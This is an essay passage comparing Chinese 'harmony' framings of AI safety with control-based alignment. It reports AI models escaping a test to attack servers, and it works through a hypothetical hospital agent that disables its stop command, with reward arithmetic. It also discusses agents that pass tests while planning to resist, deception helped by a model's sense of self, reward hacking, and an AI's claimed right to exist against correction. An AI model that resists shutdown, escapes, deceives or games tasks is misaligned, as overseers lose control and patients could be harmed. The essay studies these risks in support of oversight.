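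The journal's website had already used the standard Western examples in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), explained the incident with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Zhong also cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears are human projection. The character for harmony appears in an idiom about pulling together (*hezhong gongji*, 和衷共济), but the idiom refers to cooperation between countries. Zhong blamed the incident partly on lax American attitudes to safety, which shows that a Chinese writer can accept the danger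 and also use it to criticize the US.

Official planning documents use equally plain terms. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. It also reports that a framework from the country's AI standards body lists rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself without permission, as a key concern.

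### Other reasons for resistance

Much of the remaining resistance concerns who is giving the warning. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". According to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues that talk of existential risk from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and casts American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

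Engineers share the distrust. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that went viral in September 2026. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, in which Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI openly and cheaply, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Liu is also uneasy about the technology, expecting AI to match Liu's own specialist programming within a year and describing a "cruel arms race" that no single engineer can stop. Quoting the *Analects* in a warning about AI gives readers no reason to stop suspecting that American companies want to keep the best AI for themselves, or that Washington wants to hold China back. It may make them more suspicious if the person quoting is a foreigner.

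*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) draws lessons for AI safety from China's shift on climate change. China long resisted binding climate commitments because it saw them as a threat to its growth, and some commentators wrote of a Western "low-carbon conspiracy". Chan describes a major turning point in 2006, when a government study that took twelve agencies four years found that climate change was already damaging China's ecosystems and food security through worsening droughts. Chan concludes that AI safety, too, has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. This partly supports Chinese framing, since a warning does seem to need Chinese ownership. But Daoist respect for nature had been available to Chinese leaders throughout the years of resistance, and Chan attributes their change of mind to evidence of harm to China.

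Forecasts also matter, because people who think a danger is remote will not treat it as urgent just because it is described better. Chan writes that Chinese policymakers do not expect superintelligence soon, and jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in anything far beyond it.

Of the possible explanations, a preference for engineering arguments may fit worst with the appeal to harmony. Many senior Chinese leaders trained as engineers. By some Western accounts, in private they readily discuss complex systems, causes and indirect effects, but emotional appeals from Western intellectuals don't move them. The evidence is anecdotal, but some outreach to companies already takes an engineering approach. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) plan to check the training tasks that vendors sell to Chinese laboratories.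 A badly built task lets a model collect its reward by cheating, and the model may then cheat on other tasks. In one set of tasks that the Chinese company Xiaomi released, two thirds leaked information through the project's version history. CMLKevin and Sun say that laboratories have shown direct interest, though they are also seeking donors and so have a motive to be optimistic. Still, they have found a safety problem that a Chinese engineer would want to fix even without being concerned about safety.

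### What harmony might add

Song and Zeng cite no experiment that tests whether the language of harmony lowers resistance, so the claim rests on intuition. Researchers could test it by giving randomly chosen Chinese readers the same warning in two versions, one in the language of alignment and one in the language of harmony, and then asking what they believe and which controls they would support. Plain warnings have succeeded, so the harmony framing isn't necessary to get a hearing, but it might still help with some people, such as philosophers, or officials who want a Chinese idea to present abroad.

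A Chinese image can also express control without harmony. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), the fabled horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day. A *People's Daily* commentary (2026) quotes him as wanting it to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and able to run steadily as well as fast. In the same speech, translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he said that AI must always remain "under human control". The horse is well known in China, and its rider is expected to control it rather than negotiate values with it.

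### Stereotypes and slogans

Advice to present AI safety as harmony can easily stereotype Chinese audiences. It treats well over a billion people as one audience whose opinions come from texts more than two thousand years old. Advice to quote Aristotle to reassure Americans about AI would sound odd. The advice also depends on which passages are chosen. The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* who refuses a labour-saving machine would suit a campaign to stop AI development, and Xunzi would suit a campaign for strict rules.

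Zeng and Song are Chinese thinkers interpreting their own traditions, so the charge does not apply to them in the same way. But some of the most prominent statements of the framing were made to foreigners. Song's essay is for English readers, and Zeng's 2020 slides on harmony were for the German Ethics Council. There are counterexamples, including Zeng's chapter in the Berggruen Institute's Chinese book and the government's 2019 principles. Still, the framing may do at least as much to explain Chinese thinking abroad as to make AI safety persuasive in China.

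The word "harmony" has political associations in China. After Hu Jintao made the "harmonious society" a Party slogan, Chinese internet users began to say that a deleted post had "been harmonised" (*bei hexie*, 被和谐). To get round the censors, they also wrote "river crab" (*hexie*, 河蟹), which sounds almost the same as "harmony" (*hexie*, 和谐). Readers who know the joke could take "harmonious AI" to mean AI that censors them, with some reason, since Chinese chatbots have to follow political rules. Censorship is still a concern for this audience, and Liu broke off a passage about communism in the DeepSeek post for fear that it would not get through. For an official, though, harmony is a safe and respectable word, so the phrase could reassure a ministry but irritate the programmers it regulates.

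### What an audience accepts

Even if the word "harmony" wins people over, they may be agreeing to something other than the safety claim. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. A word as broad as "harmony" makes that difference harder to notice. Different listeners may take it to mean keeping powerful systems under control, keeping society orderly, or getting along with a helpful product.

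The language of partnership with AI can be used to encourage people to adopt it, as it was at the 2026 World AI Conference. The conference's theme was "Intelligent Partners, Creating the Future Together". An official commentary, in a translation edited by Sinocism (2026), explains the theme as a vision of AI "empowering thousands of industries" and serving daily life.

One can judge whether people accept the safety claim by what they go on to support, though whether the technical content survives the translation is a separate question. Someone who accepts the claim should favour testing a system before release, keeping the power to shut it down, and delaying its release if the tests go badly. Support for harmony with AI doesn't show acceptance, because a person can favour harmony without wanting any of these measures.

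## Does the framing distort the technical problem?

The language of harmony distorts the technical problem of alignment if engineers who rely on it build the wrong thing or test for the wrong thing.

### A stop command in a hospital

Suppose an AI agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new system overnight. Halfway through, an engineer notices that some allergies are ending up under the wrong names and sends a stop command. The agent has not noticed the error. Its training rewarded finished jobs, so it blocks the command and carries on.

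An agent can disable its stop command even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Suppose it earns 10 points for finishing its task and nothing if someone stops it, and it estimates a 30% chance of being stopped. It can expect 7 points if it leaves the command alone, and 9 if it disables the command, after losing 1 point for the effort.

In the language of control, the fault is that the stop command did not work, so designers must build one that the agent cannot block or has no reason to block. A 5-point penalty would cut the value of blocking to 4, but only for kinds of blocking that the designers foresee and can detect. They could instead give the agent the full 10 points whenever someone stops it. Being stopped would then earn as many points as finishing and take less work, so the agent might provoke the engineer into stopping it.

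*A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (D'Ambrosio, 2025) outlines a different approach, proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He would leave the agent unsure of what people want and have it learn from their behaviour. Suppose the agent sees a 70% chance that finishing is worth 10 to the hospital and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Finishing is then worth 1 on average. Leaving the decision to an engineer who knows the true value is worth 7, so the agent has a reason to obey. That reason lasts only while the agent believes the engineer knows something it doesn't, and a superintelligence might rarely believe that.

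For someone thinking about control, an agent fails if it keeps running after an engineer tells it to stop, whether or not the engineer was right. A perfectly controllable agent would also stop for a careless engineer or an intruder.

Described in terms of symbiosis, the hospital case is a breakdown in the working relationship between the agent and the staff. Designers must teach the agent to recognise what the staff need and give it a way to explain itself. They must also prepare the staff to listen, since a sudden stop could leave records split between two systems. The relationship fails if the agent ignores the engineer or if the engineer halts useful work for no reason. This is a fuller account of the night, but it doesn't establish who decides when the two disagree. Zeng and colleagues add that rule by reserving the ultimate decision for humans. Without it, a designer might build an agent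 that negotiates with staff when the hospital needs one that staff can switch off.

In the language of the virtuous person, the agent has shown poor character. A *junzi* would care more about the patients than about finishing and, like the ministers Shi Bo praised, would object openly to an order it thought mistaken. Designers must produce that character. This framing usefully counts an agent that stops only to avoid a fine as a failure too, because it may behave differently when nobody is watching. But the framing leaves out the good agent that is wrong about the facts. If such an agent believes the records are sound and that patients will need them by morning, it could block the command out of kindness. The line from the *Analects* that Di Toro uses as her title, that the noble person is not a tool, gives it some licence to refuse.

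Only the description in terms of control gives the hospital a test it can run immediately, by sending the stop command and seeing whether the agent obeys. An agent that recognised the test could pass it and still resist later, so character matters too. But if the hospital had to choose, it would be wise to start by making sure it can stop the agent.

### Harmony as an outcome

Harmony describes how things should be once the problem is solved, and designers also need to know how to get there. This objection is an inference from Zeng's texts, though one scholar of Confucianism has come close to making it. Dimitra Amarantidou of Shandong University spoke at the Nishan Forum in September 2026, near the traditional birthplace of Confucius. According to Xinhua's *Scholars explore how Confucian wisdom illuminates challenges in AI age* (2026), she said that Confucius has no answer for people who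 want to know how to control rogue AI agents. She thinks he can help them restate the question, by asking what it means to be human, and can remind them to keep humans at the centre. (Bing Song, who thinks none of the three traditions puts humans at the top, would presumably resist that last part.)

The objection applies to a speech about harmony but not to the 2025 paper, in which Zeng and colleagues propose both oversight and training for empathy. They also want several levels of safeguards for each stage of AI's development, and automated red teaming, in which AI tools search for cases where a system's preferences differ from human ones. These are recognisable methods, though unfinished. However, they make little use of the concept of harmony. The proposed evaluator would test for alignment in the ordinary sense, and Zeng and colleagues do not propose a measure of harmony.

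A more serious difficulty is that harmony needs two willing parties, and alignment is the problem of making the AI willing. Zeng and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that our fate could come to depend on a superintelligence as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. They reply that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour, whereas people can still shape the machine's. This is a good reply, but it amounts to getting the AI's motives right in advance, which alignment researchers were already trying to do. For the time after that, Zeng and colleagues offer the AI only good reasons for harmony, which would not persuade an AI that does not care about what those reasons appeal to. They admit that they cannot guarantee harmony.

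Xia (2025), who works on the philosophy of cognitive science at Beijing Normal University, reaches the same difficulty by a different argument. He argues that engineers cannot capture human values accurately in code because their systems lack common sense, and that AI would need to be embodied and form its own values by interacting with the world. He grants that an AI with values formed this way could be hostile to humans and threaten their survival. So he proposes "value symbiosis", with two design principles: humans and machines should benefit each other's survival, and they should recognise each other's values.

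Mutual benefit is a more reliable principle because it can hold between parties that do not like each other. But it lasts only while the machine gains something from people, and a superintelligence that could run its own power stations and factories might gain nothing from them. Mutual recognition also depends on the machine being willing to recognize people.

Western researchers also hope for goodwill from AI, so relying on it is not a mistake peculiar to the Chinese framing. Geoffrey Hinton discussed his own proposal in an interview with Jany Hejuan Zhao (2025), who describes it as a future built "not on dominance, but on care". Zeng also keeps external limits in place, so goodwill is only part of his plan.

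### When the standard moves

Co-alignment is harder to measure when humans are supposed to change as well. Suppose an evaluator asks how strongly people object to an AI reading their private messages, and people score 80 out of 100 while the AI scores 30, a gap of 50. Five years later, people who have lived with AI assistants score 40 and the AI still scores 30. The gap has shrunk to 10, which looks like success for alignment even though the AI has not changed.

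The example is hypothetical, but Chinese critics have described the process. Sun and Wang call it "reverse value alignment", in which people come to cede sovereignty to AI. As a remedy, they propose a balance between two subjects that would align humans and AI in their identity, ways of knowing and life cycles. This proposal is closer to Zeng's than their diagnosis suggests, and it is hard to see how such a balance would stop the more persuasive subject from changing the other.

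Zeng and colleagues reasonably reply that human values change anyway and often ought to. An AI permanently fixed to the morals of one century would preserve that century's cruelties. They cite work on "progress alignment", in which an algorithm tracks moral change, predicts where it is going and adjusts the AI to match. But a widely used AI could help bring about the predicted change, which the algorithm could then count as progress.

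Part of the remedy is to keep a record of what people valued earlier and check whether they changed their minds for reasons they can defend without the AI's help. The 2025 paper does not include such a check. Zeng and colleagues want superintelligence to remain "fundamentally human-centric" while "consciously discarding human biases and selfishness", but they do not explain who decides which human values are biases. They also want AI to reason about its own safety boundaries and rebuild them, while leaving in place red lines that nobody may cross. Engineers would first have to know which boundaries the AI may rebuild and which are red lines.

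Giving AI rights adds a further conflict. Under Zeng's 2023 principles, people should respect an AI's privacy unless it actually challenges human safety. But overseers often find out whether a system is dangerous by inspecting its internal workings, a method the 2025 paper relies on. They would therefore have to breach the AI's privacy before they knew whether the safety exception applied.

The right to exist raises a similar problem, because the principles make an exception only for an extreme existential risk to humanity. If the agent in the hospital were an AGI, the misfiled allergies would fall far short of that. Only pausing the agent, with its memory saved, would reduce the conflict. But if the repair means deleting or rewriting whatever made the agent block the command, an agent with a right to exist could object.

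### Giving a machine a self

Intrinsic alignment begins with giving an AI a sense of self and an understanding of other minds, both of which could help it deceive people. For example, an agent that understands what an engineer believes can make a blocked command look like a slow network. Zeng and colleagues concede that understanding other minds carries this risk. They answer that safety needs principled constraints, real-time human oversight and "self-other resonance", in which the AI feels another's harm as its own.

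The answer is stronger than it first looks because, as the paper notes, language models can already induce false beliefs in others. A designer therefore cannot keep them harmless by leaving that ability out, but adding concern for others might at least lead them to use it better.

It does not work as well for the sense of self. Zeng and colleagues hold that today's AI has no self, so by their own account, giving it one would add something new. An agent with a model of itself can more easily recognise a test and work out how a shutdown would affect it.

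Zhao Tingyang (2019), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the danger of AI will come from self-consciousness, not from capacity. He thinks the most dangerous thing designers could do is give an AI human emotions, desires and values, since he traces all hostility to what humans want and value. He expects a self-aware superintelligence to treat an ethical code that served only humans as a virus and delete it.

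Zhao has since turned this argument against alignment itself. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI*, quotes him as saying that making AI share our values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". He gave his reasons in a June 2025 talk at a Tsinghua University forum, a passage of which nfultz (2026) quotes in translation in an online post. He argues that humans are selfish, greedy and cruel, so an AI that learns to resemble them may become dangerous. An AI has no selfish genes, so in his view it is closer than humans are to being good by nature if they leave it alone. Zhao is applying to machines something like what Mencius believed about human beings.

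Zhao has compared a mind without desire, emotion or values to Buddha nature. Zeng's slides also present the Buddha as a model for AI, but Zeng wants AI to have empathy and altruism, which Zhao would leave out. An engineer told only to build a Buddha would not know whether to include them.

Zhao's argument is a good warning against copying human character into machines. Zeng and colleagues partly agree, since they think training on human data puts both good and evil into a model. But Zhao's argument has two weaknesses as a case against alignment in general. First, designers can try to make an AI do what people intend, or would approve of on reflection, without making it greedy. Second, an AI does not need human emotions to be dangerous. The agent in the hospital has no hatred and no self to defend, yet it blocks the stop command because stopping would keep it from finishing its job. Removing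 all its preferences would make it safe but would also stop it from moving the records.

Ding's *The Bostrom of China* summarises an earlier essay in which Zhao treats superintelligence as an existential risk and sets two conditions for living with it. Energy must be so plentiful that humans and AI do not compete for it, and an AI that tries to modify its own programming must trigger a self-destruct device. Neither condition requires the AI to be kind, though designers would still have to stop a very capable system from disabling the device.

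Like Song, Zhao draws on the *Book of Changes*, but he reaches a stricter conclusion. He argues from its idea of *shengsheng* (生生), the flourishing and continuation of life, that nobody should develop technology capable of destroying humanity.

### The assumptions in "alignment"

People who favour the language of harmony can fairly reply that "alignment" is also a metaphor. To align something is to move it until it matches a line, so the word suggests a fixed line that already exists, and it leaves open who drew that line.

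Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to a large Chinese technology company, takes this much further and calls value alignment a "pseudo-concept". He has three reasons:

- **Nobody can define the target.** Wang follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that ultimate values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure. Training on human ratings turns these conflicts into scores.
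- **Humanity is not a single subject.** A few private companies on the American West Coast choose values on everyone's behalf, which Wang calls "value ghostwriting".
- **Influence runs both ways.** People who use AI come to write and judge more as it does. Wang cites two studies of this but gives neither their titles nor their authors, so the claim is plausible but hard to check.

Wang concludes that much of what companies present as alignment is "alignment theatre", which reduces anxiety about AI without reducing the risk. He would replace alignment with deliberation, in which the people affected keep working out the values together. Companies would have to disclose who drafted their AI's values, how they settle conflicts between those values, and how much they spend on alignment.

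These demands are sensible, and they answer the question of whose values an AI should follow, but not how to make it follow any. Everyone in the hospital agrees that allergies should stay with the right patients, and the agent still blocks the command. Deliberation would not fix that. Wang's evidence that alignment has failed is also thin. He points out that OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024, ten months after launching it, but he also quotes one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". That suggests the company had other priorities, not that the problem was unreal.

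Zilan Qian, who published the English version, strongly agrees that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment is not one-way. Qian also agrees with dropping vague terms such as "AGI". But Qian finds the attack on alignment researchers too harsh, and doubts that governments should deal only with risks that have already appeared, since policy takes time to make and policymakers have to anticipate what AI will be able to do.

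The philosopher Xu Yingjin shares some of Wang's doubts but doesn't give up on the problem. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge that the human–machine alignment problem poses to DeepSeek"), he calls the current definition rather vague and notes that human groups disagree about values. He wants an AI to protect the prior views that make cultures different while screening out harmful bias. He doubts that today's large language models can do both, and favours a different design built from cooperating modules. He defines bias as a prior view that an agent clings to despite striking counterexamples. Engineers could test for that by giving a system the counterexamples and seeing whether it changes its answer.

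D'Ambrosio, an American philosopher who teaches in Shanghai, uses Daoism to question whether anyone can write values down for a machine. He retells a story about the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a sweet each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began making her brother drink more water. The usual remedy, in parenting as in AI, is to add another rule to fix the first. D'Ambrosio thinks this misses the deeper problem, because an algorithm can handle a value only after someone has turned it into mathematics. One formal guarantee of "privacy", for example, limits what an analysis can reveal about any one person in a data set, which is much less than most people mean by the word.

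He therefore writes that "AI itself is an ethic", meaning that the system already treats the world as something to calculate and optimise, whatever virtues designers add. He also distrusts AI's predictions because AI helps to bring them about. A film service predicts which films viewers will watch if it recommends them. Police who go where an algorithm sends them find crime there partly because they are looking there.

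This critique also applies to Confucianism. Chapter 2 of the *Daodejing* says that once everyone knows the good as good, there is already the not good. D'Ambrosio reads this as a warning against fixed ideals, and he compares Confucian virtues and models of conduct to AI because both are supposed to make people more predictable and easier to control. If he is right, an engineer who programs an AI to be a *junzi* makes the same mistake as one who programs it to maximise a score.

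D'Ambrosio proposes a change of attitude rather than a design, and he readily admits that the Daoist classics contain nothing about algorithms. His doubts are most useful before anyone builds the system, when a hospital can still decide whether to use an agent for the job at all. If it does use one, the limits of prediction are a good reason to insist on a stop command that works.
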